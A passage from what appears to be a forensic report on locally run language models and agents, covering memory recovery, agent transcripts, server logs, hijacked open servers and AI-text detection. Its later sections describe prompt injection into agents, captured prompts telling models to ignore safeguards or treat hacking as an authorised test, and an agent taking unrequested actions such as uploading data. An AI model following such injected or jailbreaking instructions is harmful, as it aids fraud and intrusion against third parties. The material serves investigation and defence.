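The method depends on having the weights of the model that produced the cache. When Luo and colleagues used the original LLaMA-7B on a cache from LLaMA-2-7B, it failed almost completely. They had some success on a cache from a retrained model by using the public model it was based on, scoring 0.87 on the first layer but 0.12 on a middle one. A similar model from the internet is therefore a poor substitute for the model file on the device.

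An examiner could use the same comparison to check recovered tokens, by running them through the model and seeing whether the resulting cache matches the one from the device. The numbers will probably differ slightly between processors, but a close match throughout would be good evidence that the tokens and the cache came from the same conversation. Luo and colleagues did not test the method on memory from seized devices, where parts of the cache might be missing or damaged.

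### Desktop computers and swap files

On a desktop computer, investigators can copy the whole memory with established tools. Murtuza used LiME on Linux and WinPmem on Windows, and recommends searching the copy for text associated with loading a model or with its chat template. Template markers are useful search terms because they surround each turn, so one match can lead to the rest of the conversation. However, Murtuza captured memory during the chats, not after deleting them, and gives no recovery rate.

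In one test, Ibrahim and colleagues found nine copies of an identifier in memory after a request, and the same nine after the server had been idle for ten seconds. After they stopped the server, they found none in the memory areas they examined. The data may still have been in physical memory, because the operating system may not overwrite it immediately. A copy of the computer's entire memory might reveal more, but they didn't make one.

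When memory runs low, the operating system may also move part of a program's memory to a swap file or partition on the disk (the pagefile on Windows). Hibernation saves memory to disk so that the computer can resume later. Text saved either way can remain after the program has ended and the power is off, although an investigator may need a password or key if the disk is encrypted.

Chance largely determines what reaches the swap file. Operating systems commonly move memory in pages of 4 KiB. The token numbers for the 4,096-token conversation would fill four pages, so a complete list could easily survive in swap. The conversation's KV cache would fill 131,072 pages, so a complete copy is much less likely to survive. Plain text is the easiest to find, because an examiner can search for a name or phrase without knowing which model was used. Murtuza gives no recovery rate for swap either, so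 finding nothing there is weak evidence that no conversation took place.

Some newer designs deliberately move the cache to disk. *KVSwap* (2025) proposes this for phones and other small devices, where long conversations can exhaust memory. If such designs become common, examiners may find cache data in ordinary storage. Whether it remains after a chat ends will depend on how each program cleans up.

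### Graphics memory

Many desktop computers run models on a graphics processor with its own memory. The KV cache is often stored there, where a normal copy of the computer's main memory will miss it. This is less of a problem on phones because, as *KVSwap* points out, their main and graphics processors typically share memory.

Main memory is still worth capturing on a desktop. Ibrahim and colleagues found nine copies of an identifier when they tested a model running partly on a graphics processor. The main processor still unpacks the request, applies the template and converts the text into tokens, so readable copies remain in main memory. The researchers did not test a model running entirely on the graphics processor, but these steps would normally be the same.

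Graphics memory can hold data left behind by other programs. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) recovered images left by web browsers, document readers and photo editors. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (January 2024) disclosed a flaw in graphics processors from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination that let one program read data left by another. The paper version, *LeftoverLocals* (2024), reports that on one AMD card the flaw exposed about 181 megabytes for each question to a model in llama.cpp, enough to reconstruct the answer accurately.

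That result has limited use in an investigation today. The leak came from a small, fast area of memory that programs constantly reuse. The researchers also had a listening program running on the machine during the chat, which police who arrive afterwards would not have.

Similar leftovers still turn up in current software. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-53923* describes a flaw in vLLM, since fixed, in which the server reserved graphics memory for a result but filled only part of it. The rest kept its previous contents, which could include data from other users' requests. This data would be the model's internal numbers, not readable text. If investigators have time to capture only one type of memory, main memory is the better choice because it is more likely to contain readable text.

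## What do agent frameworks record about their own actions?

Some programs, such as llama.cpp in a terminal, can work without saving the conversation to disk. An agent framework usually saves much more, because its tasks can take many steps and the user may return to them days later. Anthropic's *Manage sessions* lists what its coding agent, Claude Code, restores when a user reopens an old session, including the messages, the model, and the tool calls with their results. A tool call is the model's request for the framework to do something, such as run a command or edit a file. Claude Code often also restores the permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking.

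The documentation for TRACE lists at least 60 artifacts for an agent framework called Hermes and at least two for llama.cpp, which gives a rough idea of the difference. Frameworks vary a lot, though, and the documentation lists at least four artifacts for AutoGPT.

### The record of one step

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a self-hosted assistant that people can control through messaging apps such as Telegram. Gruber and Hilgert read its source code, installed it on a Debian Linux virtual machine and copied the disk after each action to see which files had changed. Nearly everything about the agent was in a hidden folder, `.openclaw`. The most informative files were the transcripts, which contained the conversation, the tool calls and sometimes the model's reasoning.

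In a made-up case, a fraudster has a stolen list of bank customers and tells the agent to remove the duplicates from `customers.csv`. The model writes a short script and asks OpenClaw to run it. The table shows where each part of that step would appear and what other evidence might confirm it.

| Part of the step | In OpenClaw's transcript | Possible confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A `user` message with the text and time | The same message in the user's Telegram account |
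| Model's reply | An `assistant` message, sometimes with reasoning | The inference server's memory, if the model is local |
| Tool call | A `toolCall` entry with the tool's name and the exact command | OpenClaw's runtime log |
| Command running | No separate entry | The operating system's log of new processes, if someone turned it on |
| Result | A `toolResult` entry with the output and any error | OpenClaw's runtime log |
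| Changed file | The new text, if the agent used its own editing tool | The file, its modification time and any backups |

Each tool call has an identifier that also appears in its result, so an examiner can match the two. The runtime log includes the same identifiers. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old when it starts, so investigators should copy the log before restarting anything.

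The transcript includes the script's output but not everything the script did. *Agent-Warden* (2026) proposes to fill this gap by recording new processes and file access in the kernel, the core of the operating system. That only helps if somebody installed the monitoring beforehand. On an ordinary personal computer, the best evidence of what happened to the list is probably the list, along with the script if it survives.

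Shell history is less useful here than it was for llama.cpp, because shells don't normally save commands that another program runs through them. It can still show what the person typed around the same time. Atuin, a history program described by the SANS Internet Storm Center, also saves each command's directory and duration, and whether it succeeded.

### Memory, instructions and permissions

OpenClaw also keeps files that apply to every conversation. `SOUL.md` describes the agent's personality and limits, and `USER.md` contains what the agent has learned about its user, such as their time zone and current projects. Longer-term memories go in `MEMORY.md` and a set of daily notes. Other files define scheduled tasks and hold the keys to outside accounts. OpenClaw can also keep a list of permitted commands, including when each was last used and the exact command.

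These files can outlast the conversation that produced them. If the fraudster asked the agent to remember where the customer lists were, the note might still be there. But the agent writes many of these notes itself, so an investigator should not quote a line from `USER.md` as the user's own words.

The files also change over time. Gruber and Hilgert recovered earlier versions from the transcript, which includes the text whenever the agent reads or edits a file with its own tools. They couldn't use this method to recover changes that a user made by hand. OpenClaw also doesn't save the complete text it sends to the model for each step, so an examiner can only approximate the model's input.

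Gruber and Hilgert tested a version from February 2026 that saved each transcript as a text file. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, the program now uses an SQLite database for each agent. An examiner who follows the paths in the study may therefore find only old conversations. The old text files can be valuable on an upgraded machine, because OpenClaw keeps the originals until somebody removes them.

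According to OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention*, when a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the database's ordinary records but keeps a compressed copy, with no age limit by default. It starts removing the oldest copies when the agent's session data exceeds 10 GB. A keyword search of the disk would miss the text in these copies unless the examiner decompressed them first.

OpenClaw keeps records of scheduled work for less time. By default, it removes a scheduled task's separate session after 24 hours and most of the task's run history after seven days. Evidence of what the agent did while nobody was using it can therefore disappear first.

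### Coding agents

Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session in a folder for the project. Anthropic's *claude directory* warns that this plain-text file includes anything that passes through a tool, so if a command prints a password, the transcript will contain it. Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days by default, but they can add up before then. Willison (2025), a software developer, had 379 MB of them.

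In *Lab Notes* (2026), a security practitioner's test of Claude Code, one simple request led to 97 commands. The transcript listed all of them in order, with their output, but only ordinary file permissions protected it from tampering.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, saves a similar file for each session in folders arranged by date. *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) lists prompts, replies, tool calls and decisions to approve or refuse an action among the file's contents. According to *Codex Session Files* (lin-guanguo, 2025), the first entry gives the session's start time and working directory.

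OpenCode, an open-source agent, stores its records in an SQLite database instead. Intrinsec's *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 01* identifies the database fields that record the model and its provider, which can help show whether a session used a local model. Kimi Code follows the same general pattern, keeping its settings, sessions, login details and logs in one folder, according to Kimi's *Data locations*. For an unfamiliar agent, an examiner should first look for a hidden folder named after it in the user's home directory.

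### AutoGen: a framework that saved little

AutoGen is a Microsoft framework in which several agents discuss a task until they judge it finished. In *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*, Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024) ran it on a Windows 10 virtual machine with two agents, one standing in for the user and the other solving the problem. Both used GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

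The researchers gave the agents three tasks: writing a C++ program to count prime numbers, a marketing email for car insurance, and examples of C++ code that might crash. The last two were harmless substitutes for a phishing email and malicious code. Each test started from the same clean copy of the machine. The researchers recorded the network traffic, forced the agent program to quit after the agents exchanged three messages, and then saved the disk and memory.

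In a forensic examination of AutoGen, the library was on disk in Python's package folder, with dates that showed when it was installed. The script that started the agents contained the user's first prompt. No log of the conversation that followed was found, because AutoGen had dropped its logging function in version 0.2. Some of the model's replies were in memory, but what was found there varied by task.

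The network capture showed encrypted connections, which the researchers attributed to OpenAI and did not try to decrypt. The addresses belonged to Akamai, which delivers content for many websites, so they are weaker evidence of AutoGen use than the researchers suggest, unless another record links them to the program.

Walker and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to link a piece of output to the machine that produced it. They also couldn't reliably tell whether a person or an agent had written a later prompt.

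These results cover one hosted model and an early version of AutoGen, and a longer session might have left more traces. The script named a folder, `web`, where AutoGen could save and run code, but the results do not mention its contents. Gruber and Hilgert add that Walker and colleagues did not look for reasoning or tool calls as separate kinds of evidence. AutoGen's sparse records are still a useful warning, because a developer can build an agent that runs once, prints its answer and keeps nothing.

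### Replacing the hosted model

Many agents can easily switch to a local model. Ollama's *Claude Code with Anthropic API compatibility* announced that Ollama 0.14.0 and later accept requests in Anthropic's format, so Claude Code can use an open-weight model on the same computer. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes an option for running Codex with Ollama or LM Studio, and OpenClaw's *Ollama* describes a local-only mode.

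With a local model, the framework still writes the transcript, runs the tools and checks the permissions, so most of its records should stay the same. Neither the OpenClaw study nor the AutoGen study compared hosted and local models directly, so the table is partly inferred from how the programs work.

| Record | After the switch to a local model |
|---|---|
| Instructions, tool calls and results | Still in the transcript, if the framework keeps one |
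| Memory, standing instructions and permissions | Still in the agent's folder |
| Model's name | Changes to the name used by the local server |
| Model's reasoning | May be more complete |
| Prompts and safety flags held by the AI company | Gone |
| Network traffic to the AI company | Mostly gone |

OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the model's provider returns. Gruber and Hilgert note that the companies behind Claude and Gemini return summaries and encrypted data instead of the full reasoning. OpenClaw's records may be more complete with a local model, because no company can withhold the reasoning.

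The model's name is less reliable because whoever runs a local server can usually choose it, so the examiner should also look for the server's address in the agent's settings and the shell history. Docker's instructions for using Claude Code with a local model include a command that contains both the address and the model's name. If the address points to the same computer, the examiner can look for the model file there.

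The switch can also change where temporary files go. Claude Code provides a folder for them, called a scratchpad, only if the user is signed in with a Claude account and the session uses Anthropic's API. With a local model, the agent's helper scripts would have to go somewhere else, perhaps the computer's general temporary folder.

Claude Code's web tool still sends Anthropic a site's hostname to check against a blocklist before it opens a page. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, this happens whichever provider runs the model, unless the user has turned it off. If the fraudster's agent visited a bank's website, Anthropic might receive the bank's domain name, but not the prompt or the full web address. Anthropic does not say there whether it keeps these requests, so an investigator shouldn't count on them.

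### Containers and temporary workspaces

People often run agents in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, so that a mistaken command does less damage. Removing the container can destroy the evidence inside it. Docker offers such containers, called sandboxes, for agents including Claude Code. Stopping a sandbox only pauses it, but removing it deletes it, along with any transcript stored only there.

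OpenClaw's setup is better for an investigator. It leaves sandboxing off by default, and when a user turns it on, normally only the tools run in the container. The main program writes the transcript outside the container. By default, OpenClaw also keeps the tools' working files outside, in `~/.openclaw/sandboxes`. Temporary files elsewhere in the container would still be lost when the container is removed. One configuration in a community copy of OpenClaw's documentation removes containers after 24 hours without use, or after seven days.

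The transcript may also be on a different machine. If someone uses a laptop to control OpenClaw on a rented server, the database is on the server, according to OpenClaw, and the laptop may have very little. Investigators should therefore check the connection settings and any stopped containers before concluding that an agent left no record.

### The user's instruction and the agent's choice

Because a transcript separates the user's messages from the model's, an examiner can trace a command back to what led to it. In the made-up case, the fraudster asked the agent to remove duplicates, and the model chose to use a script. If the agent had then uploaded the list to a website and no earlier message mentioned an upload, that would look like the agent's own decision. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting actions into those the user directly requested, those the agent inferred from a vague request,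 those it started by itself, and those that can't be classified from the evidence.

A message labelled `user` may have been written by another agent rather than a person. OpenClaw can create a subagent, a temporary agent that handles part of a task, and the first agent's instructions appear as `user` messages in the subagent's transcript. The examiner has to trace the subagent's session back to the one that created it. A message from Telegram is stronger evidence that a person wrote it, because OpenClaw saves the sender's name, account number and the time with the text.

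Approval records can show how closely the user supervised the agent. Codex can record whether the user approved a tool call or a setting allowed it automatically, but only in detailed telemetry that is off by default. Approving one command suggests that the user had a chance to read it, but broad permission given at the start is much weaker evidence that the user had a chance to read what the agent ran, especially if it ran 97 commands.

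The user may not have seen everything in the transcript. With some models, OpenClaw shows only the final answer and hides the reasoning and tool calls. An investigator should not assume that the user read a warning in the model's reasoning just because it was saved on their disk.

An agent can also follow instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or document it reads, which is called prompt injection. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) warns that without a record of the agent's decisions, investigators will struggle to distinguish prompt injection from an ordinary harmful mistake. They can look for the hidden instructions in the results of earlier tool calls. If a web page contained an instruction to upload customer lists, the result of the call that opened the page should include it.

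Even a complete record of tool calls may not explain why the agent made them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that such records do not show whether a call was necessary or matched the user's goal. The model's stated reasoning may help, but Gruber and Hilgert cite research showing that this reasoning often omits what influenced the model's answers.

An investigator can't reliably check a transcript by repeating the original instruction, because the agent may carry it out differently the next time. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of standing instructions. If an investigator repeats the fraudster's request and the agent runs a different command, the original transcript could still be accurate.

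## What do inference servers and networks record?

The agent framework keeps an agent's transcript, but each request to the model also goes through an inference server, which may be on another machine and keep its own log. These logs usually show when somebody used a model, but not what they asked it. In a few recent cases, though, attackers sent requests to servers that researchers were watching, and the researchers recorded the full instructions.

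### Default server logs

The location of Ollama's log depends on how someone started the program. According to Ollama's *Troubleshooting*, it is a file called `server.log` on Windows and Mac, with older Windows logs in numbered files beside it. When Ollama runs as a background service on Linux, its messages normally go to the system journal, a central log that many programs share, so an examiner who looks only for `server.log` could miss them. In a container, the messages go to the container's output. If someone started the server by hand in a terminal, the messages appear there.

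Ollama's documentation doesn't describe the entries, but in recent versions a request typically produces a line like this one:

`2026/03/04 - 21:15:10 | 200 | 8.2s | 203.0.113.7 | POST "/api/chat"`

The line gives the time, a success code, the duration, the caller's address and the type of request. Ollama writes it after it finishes answering, so this request began at about 21:15:02 in the computer's time zone. The line doesn't include the prompt or a username.

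In the made-up case of the family whose open Ollama server wrote fraudulent bank emails, the computer had no record of who connected. If the log had survived, it would probably have listed the sending server's address many times, which would have supported the family's account. Murtuza calls this log "semi-persistent" because a user can delete it or send it elsewhere.

Ollama's log also usually records when the server loaded a model and the path of the weights file. Because that file's name is based on its hash, the entry can show which weights the server loaded and when, so it is stronger evidence than the file alone. By default, Ollama keeps a model loaded for a few minutes after the last request, so one loading entry may cover a long series of requests.

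The other three servers differ mainly in where they write their logs and whether those logs include prompts. Their defaults have changed over time, so the table is a starting point for checking the version on a seized machine.

| Server | Where the log normally goes | Full prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | A file, the Linux journal or the container's output | Not by default, but debug logging has included them in some versions |
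| LM Studio | A live stream, and dated files in some versions | Shown in the live stream |
| llama.cpp | The terminal, unless the operator chooses a file | Only at a more detailed logging level |
| vLLM | The terminal, or wherever the operator sends its output | By default in older versions, but only on request in newer ones |

Until about the middle of 2025, vLLM, a server that companies often use for heavy workloads, commonly wrote the text of each prompt to its log unless the operator turned this off. The change is a loss for investigators, because an old vLLM log may contain far more than a new one. The command that started the server shows whether the operator chose to log requests, and an examiner may find it in the shell history or a service file.

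According to LM Studio's documentation, the *lms log stream* command displays the exact text going into and out of a model. A sample entry from May 2024 includes the time, the type of event and the model's identifier. A separate stream, added in version 0.3.26, covers the server's startup, endpoints and status. The documentation doesn't say that LM Studio saves either stream to disk. An investigator who finds the program running can use the command to watch new requests, but the "API prediction history" folder that Murtuza describes is a more promising source for old ones.

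Log entries from llama.cpp and vLLM often lack their own timestamps. Docker and the Linux journal add a timestamp when they store each line, so investigators should copy the timestamps along with the text. Removing a Docker container normally deletes its stored logs too.

None of these programs identifies the person making a request. Ollama, llama.cpp's server and vLLM all accept requests without a login by default (Fishbein, 2026, *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*). The caller's network address is often the only clue to their identity.

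A running server may reveal more than its log. Fishbein and a colleague scanned roughly 4,500 hosts running various AI programs and found that 59% of the llama.cpp servers were open. All of the open ones returned their model's name and hardware details to anyone who queried them, and about 37% also showed what jobs they were processing. Among open servers running ComfyUI, a program for generating images, 95% exposed a history of earlier jobs that included file locations and users' content. An investigator with authority to examine such a server should save this data before shutting it down, since some may exist only in memory.

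Intruders can also leave traces in a server's list of models. On 14 servers running LocalAI, another inference server, Fishbein found model names that an automated attack had apparently created, some of which included the time of the attempt. The owners could have seen these names by listing the models on their own servers.

### Records held by other companies

Some owners put a reverse proxy in front of the model server. This program receives requests from outside and passes them on, often after checking a password. Common proxies such as nginx record the caller's address, the time, the type of request and the amount of data returned. They don't normally record the body of the request, which contains the prompt. The model server's own log may show only the proxy's address, so investigators need both logs to trace a request to its source.

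An AI gateway is a proxy that can pass requests to several models, including commercial ones. LiteLLM is a common example. Fishbein found gateways open to the internet that held working keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If an intruder uses one to reach a commercial model, the AI company gets the prompts and can check them for misuse. However, the account belongs to the gateway's owner, and the company sees the gateway's address instead of the intruder's, so the gateway's log is the best place to find where the request came from.

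A site that distributes models, such as Hugging Face, would normally have a download's IP address, time and file name. If the publisher requires people to sign in before downloading, the site also has the downloader's account. These records can help confirm LM Studio's record of a download, or show that someone had the model by a particular date. But a person needs to download a model only once, perhaps years before misusing it, and the site may no longer have the log. It would have no record of a copy received from a friend.

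Internet providers can often match an IP address and time to a customer. Many providers have several customers share one address, in which case they also need the port, a number that distinguishes connections from the same address. vLLM's log usually includes the caller's port, while Ollama's usually doesn't. Without the port, a provider might only be able to narrow the caller to a group of households. Rules on how long providers keep records of who used an address vary by country.

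A company that rents out graphics processors may have records of the customer's account, payments and times of use, as well as how hard the processor worked and how much data entered and left. A long period of heavy use just before thousands of fraudulent emails went out would be consistent with the machine having written them, but many other kinds of work also cause heavy use. The disk may survive after the rental ends if the customer paid for persistent storage.

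Payment records are useful only if they are tied to a real identity. Fishbein describes intermediaries that accept cryptocurrency without checking customers' identities, then pay for an account with an AI company. The AI company can close that account, but its payment records lead only to the intermediary. The same problem could arise with rented hardware.

### What network traffic reveals

Traffic to a self-hosted model isn't always encrypted. Ollama's server uses plain HTTP unless the owner adds a proxy or another secure connection, and llama.cpp and vLLM also use plain HTTP by default. If someone on the internet uses an exposed Ollama server directly, any network operator between the two machines could read the prompts and answers. But operators rarely keep the contents of traffic, so investigators would usually have to arrange a lawful interception in advance.

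Encryption hides the content of network traffic, but an observer can still see which machines are communicating and when. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) explains that the size, timing and direction of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) depend on what the program is doing. Chatbot traffic is especially revealing because most chatbots stream their answers, sending each part as soon as the model produces it.

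*Whisper Leak* (2025) tested whether an internet provider could use this to identify the topic of a conversation. The researchers collected up to 21,716 encrypted exchanges with each of 28 commercial models. Some exchanges began with one of 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and the rest with unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart using only packet sizes and times. For many of the models, the classifiers could find between 5% and 20% of the conversations about money laundering without a false alarm.

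*NetEcho* (2025) goes further by trying to recover the conversation from packet sizes. If a packet carries a single token, its size minus the fixed overhead is the token's length. If it carries several, the observer learns only their combined length. Many different sentences have the same sequence of lengths, so the recovered text is a guess based on plausibility.

Investigators would have an easier job if they already had the text. Suppose they find a fraudulent email on a victim's computer and have a recording of encrypted traffic from the suspect's inference server. They could split the email into tokens using the suspected model's vocabulary and compare the tokens' lengths with the packet sizes. A long match would be good evidence that the server sent that text at that time. Neither study tested this. It would also work only if someone had recorded individual packets, which internet providers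 seldom do.

The *Whisper Leak* experiments used commercial services, where many customers share machines. A self-hosted server with a single user might give a clearer traffic pattern, but its speed depends on the hardware and settings, so the classifiers would probably need retraining for each server.

### Who runs exposed servers

The survey by SentinelLABS and Censys gives the best picture of the servers that strangers could use. It found about 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries. The 13% of hosts that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations. If the scans counted each new address as a new host, the host count is probably too high, because home internet addresses change and one computer could be counted several times.

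SentinelLABS found that 56% of the hosts were on fixed telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When it classified the owners by type of infrastructure instead, large cloud companies and telecom or residential networks each had 32%. The type of owner matters to investigators because a cloud company can identify its customer and shut down a machine, while a home user may not know that the server is open.

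The survey also collected self-reported details from the servers. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families. About 22% of hosts had a model that could interpret images, and at least 201 had a standard system prompt that contained instructions to ignore the model's safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the scans could detect only prompts that a server exposed.

More than 48% of hosts advertised support for tool calls. In Ollama, this label means only that a model can request tool calls, and the scans couldn't show whether any program was connected to carry them out. SentinelLABS therefore probably overstates the finding when it says that these hosts can run code and access other systems, which it considers the most serious risk in the survey. An attacker could still use a model with this label to direct tools on the attacker's own machine.

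Scan histories can also be useful evidence. If Censys or a similar company had scanned the family's IP address in the week of the fraudulent emails, its records might show that Ollama was open to the internet and which models it offered. These records would come from an outside party and would survive even if the family's computer had lost its log.

### An attack tool captured in development

On 12 June 2026, researchers at the security company Sysdig saw someone using an open Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool (Clark, 2026, *LLMjacking evolved*). LLMjacking means using somebody else's AI model or account without permission. The server accepted requests from anyone, so the attacker didn't need to break in.

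The tool ran on the attacker's side and used the model to make decisions. Because the server was stateless, the tool sent its full instructions for the current stage with every request. Sysdig could see these requests, so it could reconstruct the whole process. The tool began by identifying the software on a target and matching it to known weaknesses. Other stages studied web pages, wrote test attacks, chose files to read and looked for ways to gain more control over a machine. A controller linked the stages. The most frequently used stage, which searched stolen files for passwords, ran well over a hundred times.

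The instructions repeatedly described the work to the model as an authorised security test. Clark treats this as a way to keep the model cooperative, not as evidence of permission. In one version of the controller, the model could only suggest attacks, and a separate program checked whether they had worked. The instructions included that program's filename, which suggests maintained software rather than a quick script.

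The first session began at 15:43 UTC and lasted about eight and a half hours, during which the developer added stages and rewrote existing ones. When the tool returned on 14 June, it had the full set of stages from the start. Three sessions that day came from three other addresses and lasted about six and a half hours in total.

Clark attributes all four sessions to the same attacker because they used the same tool and private targets, and came from home internet connections in India. Three of the addresses belonged to one provider in Hyderabad and the fourth to another provider. Clark attributes the address changes to the normal turnover of home addresses. That explains a new address from the same provider, but a switch to another provider suggests a second connection, such as a mobile phone or a neighbour's Wi-Fi. The identical tool and targets are much better evidence of a single attacker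 than the addresses, but they don't rule out two people working together. Clark doesn't name a suspect.

The tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Ollama could not run on the server itself. The other four were open-weight models, including a version of Llama with its safeguards removed. Clark concludes that the developer had built the tool to work with different services and switched it from a paid one to the free server. These requests therefore show which models the tool was set up to use, but an investigator would need the server's replies to know which ones responded.

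All the targets were on private networks. They included practice applications the attacker had set up and addresses that matched the training labs of HackTheBox, a company that teaches hacking. Clark says the tool's purpose is still unclear and it could have legitimate uses, although taking the computing power was illegal either way. Sysdig apparently found the tool before anyone used it on a real victim.

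The captured requests could help investigators later. The tool placed the same unusual words around the output of a test command to detect a successful attack. Those words in a victim's logs would link the attack to this tool, even if the attack came from a new address or used a different model. In an intrusion that Sysdig documented in May, by contrast, the model ran elsewhere and the researchers could see only what the attacker's agent did.

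### What an ordinary owner would notice

Clark warns that most owners would have learned very little from the same attack. They would have seen a busy processor and an open port, but no sign of its stages or targets. Someone who checked Ollama's default log would probably also have found hundreds of requests from an unfamiliar address. The log would have given them enough reason to close the port and report the address, but not enough evidence to show that the requests were part of a hacking tool.

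An owner could record full requests by adding a proxy that saves them. But as Clark points out, a server that strangers can find and use is usually unmonitored, and an owner who records requests will probably also require a password. If the owner notices the misuse while the server is still running, a copy of its memory might recover some of the prompts. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with a llama.cpp server in their tests, but nobody has reported trying it on a hijacked server.

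### Other captured agents

Security companies also set up honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do. Zenity Labs, a security research group, ran decoys that imitated Ollama and LiteLLM. Between March and May 2026, it caught three apparently separate operators using them to power AI agents.

One operator sent a 140,000-character prompt containing the full instructions for Strix, an agent that tests computer systems for weaknesses. The target was a real French auction site, and repeated commands to try again suggested that a person was following the agent's progress. Zenity Labs reports that the attempt was blocked. Another operator sent definitions for 150 hacking tools from the HexStrike AI package but named no target, so the operator was probably testing the setup.

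The third operator used Codex through a decoy LiteLLM gateway that accepted a standard placeholder key. The operator had replaced Codex's usual instructions with ones that discouraged the model from refusing requests. A caller can easily fake the name of the program making a request, so Zenity Labs ran Codex against its own servers and compared the structure of those requests with the operator's. They matched closely, which is much stronger evidence that the operator used Codex than the name alone.

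The Codex requests also included a GitHub username and the name of a software project. The researchers traced these to an anonymous account that probably belonged to the operator. GitHub might be able to give police an email address or login records for the account. A default server log would not have contained this lead, because such logs don't normally include the part of the request where the names appeared.

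Symantec researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar published a similar finding on 21 October 2026. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that their decoy captured instructions for an agent that could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The instructions defined about 74 tools, including ones for finding new targets, stealing passwords and controlling infected machines. The decoy didn't run any of these tools, so the capture shows what the operators wanted the agent to do but not whether it ever succeeded.

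Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that a day later, the model received a request from a different address to decode a hidden script. The script would have installed software to mine the cryptocurrency Monero, and Poireault adds that it was designed to erase logs. If such a script had run on a machine, investigators might have to rely on copies of the logs stored elsewhere, or on the records of a proxy or internet provider.

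Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Markovic reports that most were searches for open models, attempts to use stolen keys or checks for exposed settings files. Most unfamiliar addresses in a server log therefore probably belong to scanners that never used the model. Long request times and repeated calls to the chat function are better signs that someone did use it.

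## Can generated text, images or code be traced to a model or a user?

Sometimes investigators have only the fraudulent email, fake photograph or malicious script, without a server log or a suspect's computer. They may want to know whether AI made it and, if so, which model, on which machine and at whose request. The output alone helps answer some of these questions more than others.

| Question | Evidence in the output | What it can support for a self-hosted model |
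|---|---|---|
| Did AI make it? | Style, or a hidden statistical mark | A lead from style; strong evidence from a mark |
| Which model? | Style, a mark, or settings saved in an image file | Often the model's family, if it is among the known candidates |
| Which machine? | Almost nothing in a finished file | The type of hardware, if investigators can still question the model |
| At whose request? | The user's prompt, if an image file contains it | A person, but only together with other records |

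### Human or machine?

Detectors are programs that try to tell AI text from human text, usually by its style or by how predictable the words are. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared nine of them. Each detector's score was how often it rated a random AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a random human text, so guessing would score 50%. On ordinary test texts, four ready-made detectors scored between 66% and 77%, while five that the researchers had trained on similar texts scored almost 100%. On texts about new subjects and from newer models, the ready-made detectors scored between 51% and 80%, and the trained ones stayed above 96%. The result from a ready-made detector is therefore only weak evidence of whether AI wrote a suspicious email.

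Even a good detector can mislead when few of the texts it checks are AI-written. Suppose a bank runs 10,000 emails through a detector that flags 90% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones.

| AI-written emails among the 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

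The detector is equally good in all three rows, but when only 100 of the emails are AI-written, a flagged email is slightly more likely to be human-written than AI-written.

When this detector flags an email, the odds that AI wrote it rise by a factor of 90 (the 90% detection rate divided by the 1% false-positive rate). If the odds start at 1 to 99, they become 90 to 99. If investigators have good reason to suspect a particular email and put the odds at even, a flag raises them to 90 to 1. Running the same detector again adds very little, because it will probably repeat any mistake. A correct flag doesn't show fraud either, since plenty of honest people write emails with AI.

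### The green-list test

A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that software adds as a model generates text, can greatly reduce false alarms. *BiMark* (2025) explains the best-known method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023.

Before the model generates each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to randomly split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

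Let T be the number of tokens in a text, γ the share of the vocabulary on each green list, and G the number of green tokens in the text. Text without the watermark should contain about γT green tokens. The test measures how far the real count exceeds this:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens above the expected count, and the bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance. A text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25 has an expected count of 50 and a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.12. If it has 90 green tokens, z = 40 / 6.12 ≈ 6.5.

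The normal approximation usually used with this test implies that unmarked text would score that high about once in 30 billion times. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) warns that this approximation understates false alarms. An exact calculation for these numbers gives about once in 1.5 billion, 20 times as often but still negligible for a bank checking 10,000 emails. Both calculations treat each token as an independent trial, so they are less reliable for repetitive text.

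Detection is much weaker on short text. A 20-token message with the same proportion of green tokens, which is nine, has a z of about 2.1, and text without a watermark would score that high about one time in 25. Editing also weakens the result, because detection needs a long enough passage that stays close to what the model wrote, according to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024).

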